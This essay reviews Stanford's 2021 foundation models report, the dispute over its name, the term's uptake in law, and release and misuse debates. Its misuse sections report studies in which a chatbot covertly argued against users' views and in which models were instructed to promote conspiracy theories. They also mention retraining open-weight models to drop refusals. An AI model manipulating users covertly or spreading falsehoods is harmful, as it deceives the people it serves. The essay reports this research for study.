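# Stanford's 2021 report on foundation models and how its framing held up

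## What the 2021 report defined and argued

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, is a 200-page report on large AI models that developers train once, on very broad data, and then adapt to many uses. Its 114 authors, from across Stanford University, named these "foundation models" and argued that the models were changing how people build AI systems, with consequences well outside computer science. The report's 26 sections fall into four parts: what the models can do, where people might apply them (healthcare, law and education), the technology, and the effects on society. It first appeared on 16 August 2021 and was last revised in July 2022.

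The project grew out of surprise at GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived the report, recalled in a CS224U Podcast episode (2022) that he had been sceptical of such models. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could answer questions, summarize documents, translate and reformat dates. Liang first suggested to a colleague, half-jokingly, that Stanford train its own GPT-3. Further conversations persuaded him that copying the model would miss most of what a university could contribute. In March 2021, students, faculty and researchers formed an informal group that became the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The center started with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021).

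Liang and Rishi Bommasani coordinated the writing, but a different team wrote each section. Four people wrote the section on AI safety, for example, and nine wrote the one on the ethics of scale. The authors warn that not all of them hold all the views in the report, so a quoted passage may not represent the whole group's views.

### Pretraining, self-supervision and adaptation

A team that wanted software to answer questions, or to tell cats from dogs, used to collect examples of that one task with the right answers attached and train a model on them. These labelled examples can be expensive. For example, only someone with medical training can annotate a brain scan. With pretraining, developers avoid much of this cost. They first train a model on a general task with plentiful data, then adapt it to the task of interest.

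The general task usually comes from self-supervised learning, in which a program automatically makes exercises from unlabelled data. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, learned by guessing missing words from the words on either side, as in "I like ___ sprouts". The original sentence contains the answer, so nobody has to label anything and the training set can grow to the size of a large part of the web. GPT-3 learned by guessing the next word. In Stanford Engineering's podcast *The future of AI Chat*, Liang gave the example of "Stanford was founded in", which a model can continue correctly only if it has picked up something about Stanford. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

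The trained model is then adapted to a new task, often by fine-tuning or prompting. In fine-tuning, a developer continues the training on examples from the task, which changes some or all of the parameters. A company might fine-tune a model on its internal documents, for example. In prompting, the user puts a description of the task or a few worked examples into the input, and the parameters don't change. Adding "TL;DR" to an article, for instance, can be enough to get a better summary. The choice depends partly on access, since customers who can buy only a model's outputs are limited to prompting. Intermediate methods freeze most of the model and train the small remainder. They sometimes match full fine-tuning while updating a thousandth as many parameters.

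Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model by two features. Its developers train it on "broad data", usually through "self-supervision at scale", and people can then adapt it to many different "downstream tasks", meaning the applications that others build on the model. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require language, so it covers CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, as well as models of computer code and protein sequences. It is vague about how broad the data and how wide the range of tasks must be. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the novelty of foundation models to their scale and its effects, and do not claim a new technique. Deep learning was standard by 2021, as was transfer learning, which applies what a model has learned on one task to another.

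### Emergence and homogenization

The central argument depends on two terms. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training without being explicitly built in. Homogenization means that many applications come to share the same methods and, eventually, the same few models. The authors trace a rise in both across three periods.

As machine learning spread in the 1990s, programmers stopped writing out how to solve a task and let the procedure emerge as an algorithm learned from data. They could use a single generic algorithm, such as logistic regression, for many applications, but experts still had to convert raw images or sentences into useful features by hand. From about 2010, deep learning removed much of that manual work. Neural networks took in raw pixels, the features emerged in training, and developers could use one network design for many problems. With foundation models,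 whole abilities emerge, and developers share the trained model as well as the design. By 2021, nearly all the leading systems in natural language processing were adaptations of BERT or a few similar models.

When many applications share one foundation model, an improvement to the model benefits all of them. Fields with few labelled examples and expensive experts, such as law and medicine, stand to gain a great deal. But a defect in the model also spreads to every application. The report's ethics section compares this to a manufacturing fault in a part used in many cars or aeroplanes. The safety section describes a worse case, in which the same model is used in several critical functions and in the failsafes meant to catch their errors, so that all of them fail together.

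Engineers usually manage the risk of shared parts by inspecting them, but emergence makes foundation models hard to inspect. Nobody designed GPT-3's abilities one by one, so there is no specification to check it against, and its failures can be as unexpected as its skills. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" therefore concludes that wide reuse of a component is dangerous when even its makers do not know what it can do or where it fails.

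The strength of this argument depends on how much of a defect survives adaptation. In the abstract, Bommasani and colleagues say without qualification that defects are "inherited by all the adapted models downstream". They are more careful in the body of the report. In the fairness section, they expect the shared model to determine many of the harms because adaptation takes little work compared with pretraining, but they also call for research on how a model's biases relate to harm in use. In the ethics section, they add that homogenization "is not inevitable" and that developers might suppress a bad behaviour each time they adapt the model. In 2021, then, the claim that defects are inherited was more a well-reasoned expectation than a measured result.

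The authors also use both terms in two senses. In the broad sense of emergence, anything a system learns from data is emergent, including the rule a simple spam filter learns. Elsewhere they mean an ability that appears in a large model, was scarcely present in smaller ones, and surprised its makers. Their main example is prompting. GPT-3 could take on a new task from instructions in its input, while GPT-2, its predecessor with about a hundredth as many parameters, had shown only the "barest glimpses" of this ability.

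These two senses raise different concerns. Learned behaviour is hard to inspect in a model of any size. An ability that appears only with scale is hard to forecast, so tests on a small model can mislead people about a large one. This was a practical problem for universities. Researchers can cheaply use small models to study improvements that follow smooth trends as models grow, but prompting barely worked on small models, which left little to study. Even a finished model's abilities were hard to determine. GPT-3, for example, became much better at addition once users put commas in the numbers. The safety section's authors reasoned that because nobody can try every possible prompt, nobody can safely say that such a model is unable to do a task.

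The introduction uses "homogenization" mostly for methods and models, whereas the ethics section uses it for many systems consistently rejecting, misclassifying or mistreating the same person. If ten employers screen applications with software adapted from one model, and that model misreads some harmless feature of a candidate's CV, all ten may reject her. At least one of ten unrelated systems, each just as error-prone, would probably have let her through. Bommasani and co-authors later called this "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) and tested whether sharing models causes it.

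Counting how many companies use one model is not enough to tell how many people the same errors will affect. Adaptations of a single model might differ enough that their errors fall on different people, and models that different teams train separately can still share mistakes if they learn from the same data. In an example from the ethics section, models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, often relied on a background of green grass to recognize a cow.

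### From data to deployment

Bommasani and colleagues divide the development and use of foundation models into five stages, of which training gets the most research attention. The first stage is data creation. People produce the data, usually for purposes unrelated to AI, and all of it has an owner. The second is curation, the selecting and filtering that even the most permissive crawl of the internet requires. The third is training, which turns the curated data into a foundation model. The fourth is adaptation, which yields another model in a research paper but a whole system in a product, with added rules, filters for toxic output and checks against trusted documents. The last is deployment to users, commonly to a growing share of them so that problems surface before everyone is exposed. Monitoring after deployment feeds back into the earlier stages.

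A single company can own the entire chain, but doesn't have to. Chains can also be longer than the diagram shows. For example, OpenAI made Codex, a model that writes code, by training GPT-3 further, and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot runs on Codex.

This arrangement explains why the authors find harm easier to judge in a deployed system than in a model. A deployed system has a purpose and a known set of users, so an investigator can ask whom it fails and how the failure harms them. A foundation model has neither until someone adapts it. A model that sometimes writes abusive text may be tolerable behind a good filter and harmful without it. The fairness section therefore separates "intrinsic biases", which are properties of the model, from "extrinsic harms", which people suffer in a particular application. A speech model that performs poorly on African American English has an intrinsic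 bias, which leads to extrinsic harm when an employer uses the model in job interviews or a court uses it to transcribe testimony.

Many researchers and engineers work only on training and have to make decisions long before any application exists. For them, the report proposes a set of stand-in tests that represent likely uses, along with a commitment to publish the results, much as suppliers of metals and plastics publish data sheets for buyers who will make many different products. It concedes that this is only a partial solution, since no automatic score can replace knowledge of the social setting in which a system operates. Information also has to flow back to the original model's makers. In 2021, a developer who found a bias in an adapted model had no routine way to tell them, so a dozen separate complaints with one common cause could easily have looked like unrelated faults.

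### Why "foundation"

The group found the existing terms inadequate. "Language model" was too narrow, since the same approach was spreading to images, proteins and much else. "Self-supervised model" described only the training objective, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything interesting happened after pretraining. The group also thought that neither of these technical terms would convey to outsiders how much was changing. "General-purpose model" captured the range of uses but, in the group's view, did not show that the models were unfinished and needed adapting.

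In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang described the search for a better name, which took several weeks. Candidates included "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". The center held a tournament in which every member could weigh in, and "foundation model" won, though it was not everyone's favourite. A foundation is laid first and is of little use until something is built on it. The word also carried a warning the authors wanted, because anything built on a bad foundation is in danger, and they did not think anyone could yet vouch for these models.

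The Stanford researchers chose "foundation" over "foundational" because, Bommasani and Liang argued, "foundational" would imply that the models supply the fundamental principles of AI, a claim they rejected. A foundation can also be bad, since people speak of shaky foundations, but "shaky and foundational" sounds wrong. Bommasani and Liang also denied that the models were the foundation of AI as a field, and described them as one increasingly important component of an AI system. They did not want to retire older terms such as "large language model", which would still describe how developers had made a model, while "foundation model" would describe what others used it for. Many readers still took the name as a larger claim and objected to it.

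## The dispute over the name and what became of the term

On 23 and 24 August 2021, a week after the report appeared, the Stanford center held a workshop where several guests attacked the name. The organisers had invited likely critics. The keynote speakers included Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who spoke on "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI", and the panels mixed academics from other universities with researchers from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI (Stanford CRFM, 2021). The center also published long critical commentaries on its website, and Bommasani and Liang replied in October.

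Much of the dispute arose because the name didn't specify what the models were a foundation for. Bommasani and Liang meant the applications that developers build on them. But the workshop's description announced "a sweeping paradigm shift in AI", and many people took the name as a claim that the models were a foundation for the whole field.

### Grounding

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the workshop that the term was "horribly wrong" (Wired, 2021) and that language models were "castles in the air". He meant that the models lack grounding, the connection between words and what one perceives and does in the physical world. A child learns the word "cup" partly by reaching for cups, whereas GPT-3 was trained only on text.

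Malik was more measured in writing. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, he endorsed training one big generic model and then fine-tuning it, which his own group had done for object detection in 2014. He rejected the suggestion that language models offer a template for all AI research, though he conceded that this claim was "perhaps stronger" than the Stanford group intended. He holds the embodiment hypothesis, a common view in cognitive science that intelligence develops through a body's interaction with its surroundings. He therefore thought that approaches which neglected perception, action and commonsense physics were unlikely to get beyond "narrow" AI.

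Bommasani and Liang agreed that grounding matters and quoted Malik's list of missing components with approval. They replied that a foundation model need not be a language model. Besides CLIP, they pointed to MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT, which combined a language model with a neural model of physical dynamics. This is a good defense of foundation models as a class, but it does little to defend language models, which were Malik's target and, as Bommasani and Liang acknowledged, the most prominent foundation models at the time.

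Liang returned to the subject in April 2022 with a talk at a Santa Fe Institute workshop called "Are Foundation Models Castles in the Air?" According to the workshop report, *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), he argued that large data sets hold more information about the world than people assume. Blind children, for instance, learn to use colour words surprisingly well, and language contains many examples of their use. He also described models that learn to predict sequences of images, such as the steps in making a peanut butter sandwich. Labelling the actions mostly shortened training and did less to improve final performance.

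According to the workshop report, Liang's position was hard to pin down. He defended scaling up but acknowledged that a foundation model might also take in images or form part of a robot's control system. If the models turn out to need such additions, the people who insisted on grounding would be proved right.

The evidence as of 2026 supports Malik's position more strongly for robots than for language models. Robotics researchers now train "vision-language-action" models, in which a single network turns camera images and written instructions into motor commands. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 can fold laundry on different robots without retraining for the task, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities, the best team in the 2025 challenge fully completed only 12.4% of tasks. Success rates reach 89.4% on RLBench,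 which is also simulated, but its tasks are short and its settings are controlled.

Stanford HAI identifies data as the biggest constraint. Text is plentiful online, but robot training data has to come from a physical robot or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive. This diagnosis differs somewhat from Malik's, since a model can have cameras and motors and still have too little training data to work in a kitchen.

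Malik also wrote that large language models had "only shown their power in 'narrow' AI settings", which is no longer true. By early 2026, leading models scored between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, all without a body. These scores don't show whether the models understand what they write about, and researchers still disagree about what understanding would require. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) separates grounding from embodiment, two requirements that Malik had joined.

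### Reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that a foundation has to be dependable. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, they contrasted the models with an operating system, which stores and retrieves files with "essentially perfect reliability", so other people can write a word processor on top of it. GPT-3 lacked that reliability. When they gave it a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. BERT correctly completed "A robin is a" with "bird", but gave the same answer for "A robin is not a".

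Marcus and Davis then listed seven things that a real foundation for AI would need:

- a model of the world that the system keeps up to date;
- knowledge that it can reuse in new inferences;
- an ability to reason about relations between things, as well as to identify them;
- compositionality, the ability to understand a whole phrase from its parts;
- common sense about time, space and causality;
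- an ability to reason from what it knows;
- a capacity to represent human values.

They called it misleading to relabel pretrained language models as foundations when the models had none of this. They also quoted the Stanford report's admission that nobody fully understood the quality of the foundation, and asked why anyone would then choose such a grand name.

Bommasani and Liang answered that foundations can be shaky. This rebuts the charge that they were praising the models, but it is less convincing as a defence of the word, because they also wanted it to suggest "reliable bedrock", at least as a goal. There was little disagreement about the facts. Liang told the CS224U Podcast in June 2022 that foundation models, at least the current generation, would "never be correct by construction", since they emerge from data and nobody constructs them. He thought it wrong to excuse their mistakes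 on the grounds that people make mistakes too, and wanted to hold the models to the standard of ordinary computers.

Marcus and Davis had a weaker case when they accused the Stanford group of ignoring older ideas. They wrote that the report never suggested drawing on what linguists know about language or psychologists know about cognition. But the report's language section compares the models with children, who learn from far less data, and raises the question of what signals beyond text might close the gap. Bommasani told the CS224U Podcast in April 2022 that the group had deliberately left out causality and symbolic methods because it was not writing a survey of AI. He and Liang expected these approaches to work alongside foundation models. For example, a foundation model could quickly propose an answer, and a slower formal method could work from it.

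Some of Marcus and Davis's claims were specific enough to check five years later. They wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had "no natural way to interface with databases", so it was not obvious how to get a model to answer "How much is 1256 Indian rupees in Danish Krone?". Siri could answer it by looking up the exchange rate and multiplying.

A current model can do much the same through tool use. The developer gives the model descriptions of the programs it may call, such as a currency service or a calculator. The model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. τ-bench tests this in simulated shops and airlines, where a model has to talk to a customer, follow company policy and make the right changes to a database. In early 2026, the seven leading models in Stanford HAI's report succeeded on 63% to 70%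 of tasks at the first attempt, so they can work with databases but still fail about a third of the time. The solution also owes something to Marcus and Davis, who doubted what foundation models could do "on their own" and praised systems that combined several techniques.

The claim about arithmetic has held up less well. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working entirely in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry, which reached the silver-medal standard, divided the work much as Bommasani and Liang had predicted. Its AlphaProof component proposed proofs, and a program called Lean checked every step.

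Marcus and Davis also wrote that the models' practical impact had been modest outside a few language applications such as translation and web search. That was fair in 2021. Even in June 2022, Liang's main example of a successful text-generating product was GitHub Copilot, with a programmer checking its suggestions. The claim no longer held after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the public began to use such a model directly.

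Their general complaint about reliability has held up better than their specific examples. Stanford HAI contrasted the Olympiad medal with results on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, where the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people were right 90.1% of the time. On OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. People also fail many of those tasks, and the models came within six percentage points of human accuracy.

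But Marcus and Davis had compared the models with an operating system, and an operating system that failed to open a third of its files would be unusable. Builders can tolerate errors when something else checks the output, as Lean does for a proof, but they have more trouble when the user has to take the answer on trust.

### Inevitability, other research and money

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote on Twitter that the name "foundation models" was a brilliant "PR stunt" because it "presupposes them as inevitable to any future in AI". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked during the workshop whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the questions under discussion. Bommasani and Liang replied that the models' trajectory was not inevitable and that, for example, developers could stop scraping data indiscriminately and more people could gain access to the models. Bommasani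 later told the CS224U Podcast that "inevitable" was an odd word for things that already existed.

The report did answer Bender's question. In a discussion of "when not to build" in the ethics section, Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can refuse to make a model. They add that refusal has to be partly collective, since one company that goes ahead puts pressure on the rest. Riedl's objection is harder to answer. A name can make one line of research sound like the base for all the others, even if the people who chose the name say they want to change the direction of that research.

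Marcus and Davis reported that Bender also feared hype about foundation models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" and leave little for other research. Her tweet, as Tech Monitor quoted it, was about "LLMs & associated overpromises", so she was objecting to more than the name. Malik, drawing on forty years in AI, similarly thought that the field tended to over-invest in its current paradigm, and that universities should pursue a range of approaches while Google, Facebook and Microsoft paid for large language models.

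Bommasani and Liang answered that attention to foundation models "need not displace" other work, and that everyone at the center also pursued other research, some of which contradicted the approach. Their reply described their own intentions, but the critics were worried about what referees and funders would do, and a center's intentions have limited influence over either. Davis told Tech Monitor, without giving figures, that it had already become hard to publish a paper that wasn't based on a large language model.

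Another charge was that the new name would separate the models from existing criticism of large language models. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of these models. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute pointed out that someone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history, and called the renaming an "attempt at erasure" in Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*.

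Bommasani and Liang accepted that the history "may be lessened or even erased". But they argued that the term gave existing criticism more weight, because a fault in a language model matters more once many other systems are built on it. Their argument is sound, and the report cites Gebru and Bender's paper in its opening paragraph. However, the argument doesn't resolve Whittaker's concern about what people would find when they searched. The older term survived. Stanford HAI's 2026 index labels DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "LLM", and uses "foundation models" when discussing robotics.

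Some critics suspected a financial motive for the name. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had "huge respect" for the researchers but told Wired that a fancy name and a new center looked like "flag planting", which could help with fundraising. Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist who worked on the report, said on a podcast in April 2022 that he had thought of the group as a counterweight to the technology companies. He was surprised that outsiders thought Stanford benefited from those companies and saw the report as "power cheering on power". In the same conversation, Bommasani agreed that the paper could have discussed funding.

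The July 2022 version of the report states that the center receives money from Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation, and that this funding "was not directly related to this report". The disclosure is useful, though it came almost a year after the argument and gives no amounts. Google and Microsoft were building the models that the center had set out to scrutinise. Liang said in June 2022 that if the center found a serious problem in a company's model, it would first give the company a chance to fix it, as security researchers do, and go public if the company refused.

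### The term in law

Lawmakers took up the term within two years. In its June 2023 amendments to the European Union's AI Act, the European Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". This definition clearly resembles Stanford's. The Parliament wanted to impose duties on the companies that supply such models, in addition to the rules for people who use them in products.

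The final Act of 2024 keeps separate duties for these models but replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", using the adjective that the Stanford group had considered and rejected. It retains parts of the 2021 wording, including "self-supervision at scale" and the reference to "downstream" systems. However, the Act defines a model by whether it "is capable of competently performing" many tasks, rather than by whether people can adapt it to them, as Stanford did.

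In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". It covered models trained on broad data with self-supervision that also had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed at a high level, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose serious risks to security or public health. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

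The term reappeared that September in California's SB 53, a law on the safety practices of leading AI developers. The law's definition of a foundation model follows the European Parliament's discarded text almost word for word. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

The added thresholds make up for the lack of a minimum size in the 2021 definition. That definition was meant to include BERT and would be far too broad for a law about dangerous capabilities. Legislators wanted a word for a component that many others depend on, so that they could put obligations on its maker. They did not use "foundation" as a compliment in any of these texts, and their use is fairly close to the one Bommasani and Liang had defended.

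### Whether the models are still unfinished

The Stanford group rejected "general-purpose model" because the term didn't convey that the models were incomplete. Their incompleteness was easy to see in 2021, when GPT-3 needed the right prompt or some fine-tuning before it could do a task reliably. In June 2022 Liang still described open-ended chatbots as "definitely not ready for deployment at scale".

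ChatGPT appeared five months later, and people now use such models directly as assistants and agents. Even AI2050's profile of Liang, *Community Perspective*, describes foundation models as "highly capable, general purpose" and gives ChatGPT as an example.

The main change is that the company that pretrains a model now usually finishes it too, before selling it. It uses the methods Liang described in the same 2022 interview, training the model further on people's preferences between answers and on many tasks written as instructions. The pretrained network is as unfinished as GPT-3 was, but few customers see it. California's law reflects this change by counting the computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the frontier threshold.

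The word "unfinished" is easier to defend when a business is building on the model. An airline that wants a model to change bookings has to supply its policies, its database and the tools for altering it, and decide when a person should step in, so the model is still a component for the airline. Someone who asks the same model to explain a medical letter is using a finished product. Because the report counts prompting as adaptation, that person could be said to finish the model by typing a question, but by that standard any tool that waits for instructions, such as a pocket calculator, would also be unfinished.

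The distinction affects who is responsible for mistakes. On the CS224U Podcast, Potts pointed out to Liang that if a customer builds on a model and it sends out something hateful, the supplier can blame the customer's use and the customer can blame a faulty product. Liang had no full answer. He thought a company selling a complete product was responsible for whatever happened, while a company selling access to a model needed to provide something like a specification sheet, although no sheet could cover every use. A supplier that calls its model unfinished has some grounds for saying that whoever finished it shares the blame. Those grounds are much weaker when the supplier has trained the model to be an assistant and offers it directly to the public.

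## Misuse and the release of models, from GPT-2 to 2026

A company that trains a foundation model also has to decide whether to release it to others. OpenAI made that decision publicly in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI released only a version with 124 million. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

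### What OpenAI learned between stages

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI wanted to study each version before releasing a larger one, because language models tend to write more coherently as they grow. Delaying the larger versions also gave other researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read.

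OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical knowledge, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. It had no comparable way to monitor groups working for governments.

Outside partners tested the larger versions before their release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University picked out the most readable fake news articles by GPT-2 and showed them to people. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as real New York Times articles, so the last increase in size made little difference. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly.

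Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish the result, but a group at Brown University published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that keeping the full version secret would not stop anyone motivated enough to rebuild it.

Staging by size works only if a small model is a good guide to a larger one, which emergence makes doubtful. A developer can instead stage a release by audience, giving the same model to more and more people. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering access to a hosted copy before releasing the parameters. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the parameters leaked 12 days later, which ended the staging.

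### The 2021 argument for release

In the ethics section of the 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues make a case for release that runs roughly as follows:

1. The most powerful harms, such as large-scale disinformation, cyberwarfare and targeted phishing, come from sophisticated or institutional actors.
2. Those actors could probably build a similar model themselves, so withholding one would do little to stop them, and their harms should not weigh heavily in the decision.
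3. That leaves harms by people who can use a model but could not build one: spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating on tests.
4. The few teams able to build foundation models cannot imagine every good use or find every fault, so access for outsiders is valuable.
5. This value outweighs the remaining harms, so developers should favour release.

Step 2 assumes that the people who could do great harm with a model are those who could afford to train one. This was a reasonable assumption about disinformation in 2021. A Russian influence operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and according to the report, most states could afford to train a model.

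But training is a huge one-time expense, while running a finished model is cheap. Stanford HAI's 2024 index put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $78 million, more than six times that Russian budget. Someone who already has a large model's parameters can rent a server to run it for tens of dollars an hour. A criminal gang or a small state may be able to afford to run a large model but not to train one, so release gives them a model they couldn't have built. As training costs rise relative to running costs, the number of such groups grows and step 2 becomes weaker.

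Step 3 also makes the remaining harms sound milder than they are. The report's misuse section describes a fake pornographic video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, who left public life for months because of it. The release argument covers that kind of attack only with the word "abuse".

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" argued that developers should not publish everything at once. It said that companies were unlikely to release models trained on proprietary data, and that nobody should release models trained on private data such as medical records. For proprietary models, it recommended outside audits during a staged release.

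They also thought that developers should not choose the auditors, because a company that does so invites suspicion that it is favouring its friends or managing its public image, and auditors who fear losing access may keep quiet about embarrassing outputs. They proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or alternatively federal auditors, pick people from a range of disciplines and parts of society. They did not explain who would appoint the board or why a company would submit to it.

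### The misuse forecast

Antoine Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman, who wrote the misuse section, predicted that foundation models would make harmful content better, cheaper and more personal. A government that wanted to deceive people abroad previously had to hire writers who knew the language, and each one could expose the operation. A model would remove that risk and make it easy to adapt one message to many audiences. In 2016, Russian accounts had reworked the same arguments about Syria by hand for Black Lives Matter activists and for Texas secessionists.

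The prediction about cost is the easiest to check. People in Russia had paid American freelancers between $75 and $200 per article. An 800-word article is roughly 1,100 tokens, the word fragments that suppliers charge by. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-5 output when the model launched in 2025, so generating the article would cost about one cent. The freelancers' fees were roughly 7,000 to 18,000 times as much. A model that reasons at length before writing might use ten times as many tokens, which would raise the cost to 11 cents.

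The paper predicted that operations would keep a few editors to fix the models' mistakes. If an editor earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each article, the cost per article rises to about $5, nearly all of it wages. Commissioning the article would cost 15 to 40 times as much. However, cheaper articles don't give an influence operation the convincing accounts and readers it also needs.

### Predicted and measured effects

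Models have become more persuasive than the misuse section predicted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They measured agreement with each position on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of people who had chatted about something neutral. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance and stood to win up to £1,000, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

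The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from quantity. They sent replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

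In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and an AI system raised it by 21 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

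Personalization has mattered less than the 2021 report predicted. Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that AI messages tailored to the recipient were much more persuasive than a single generic message. Models can make tailored messages cheaply, as the report expected, but a propagandist may gain little from them.

All these participants had agreed to take part and pay attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and most experiments test only acceptance. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.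 After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

Real-world evidence also suggests that getting people's attention is the main obstacle. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign during the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters whom chatbots texted replied. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. But OpenAI caught these operations, and a more successful one might be harder to notice. Tadepalli also argues that Republicans bought most of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than polls predicted, but this is weak evidence because too much else affects an election.

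The misuse section was therefore right that the supply of persuasive content would grow, but that growth has not yet produced a comparable increase in influence. This is no reassurance about harassment, because a fake video can humiliate its victim even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### Detecting AI text

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* also expressed hope that foundation models would be good at detecting what other models wrote, though it predicted an arms race and some false accusations. OpenAI's best detector in 2019 recognized text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the samples were fake. The detector would be much less useful on a website where only one post in a hundred was fake. If it were equally accurate on real and fake text, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes among 10,000 posts but also flag 495 genuine posts, so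 about five out of six accusations would be wrong.

AI-written text became harder to detect as models improved. In January 2023, OpenAI launched a detector that, in its own tests, caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Even a perfect detector might do little to counter AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

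Suppliers can also look at how people behave. Solaiman and colleagues expected signals such as the number of accounts sharing an internet address to remain central, however good the text became. A company that hosts its model can see what its customers request and close their accounts. It can also train the model to refuse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. Most increased people's belief in them, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Neither monitoring nor refusal training is dependable for an open-weight model, because people can run it on their own computers and retrain it to comply.

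### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The misuse section covered only manipulative content and harassment in detail. The argument for release briefly mentioned cyberwarfare as something a capable state could manage without help. Policy soon moved towards such dangers, and President Biden's 2023 order was partly aimed at models that could help non-experts make biological weapons or help people find and exploit software flaws.

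These dangers are a stronger challenge to step 2 of the argument for release. An influence campaign must hold many people's attention for a long time, which favours large organisations. A small group might need only one pathogen or one serious software flaw to cause harm. If a model supplied the expertise such a group lacked, it would matter a great deal that the group could never have trained the model itself.

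### The proposed review board

By May 2022, some of the Stanford researchers sounded more cautious. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues warned in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* that even if every current model was acceptable to release, later ones might not be. At the time, Meta and EleutherAI favoured open release, OpenAI let the public use its models only through its own servers, and Google had published only papers about its largest models.

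The proposal, by Liang, Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich, divided release into four questions. The first was what to release, which could be a paper, the code, the training data, access through a server or the parameters themselves. The second was to whom, starting with trusted colleagues, then approved applicants, then the public. The third was when, which they thought should depend on safety results and on what other models already existed, as well as on the time elapsed. The fourth was how, and they wanted developers to maintain a release like software, with a public way to report faults.

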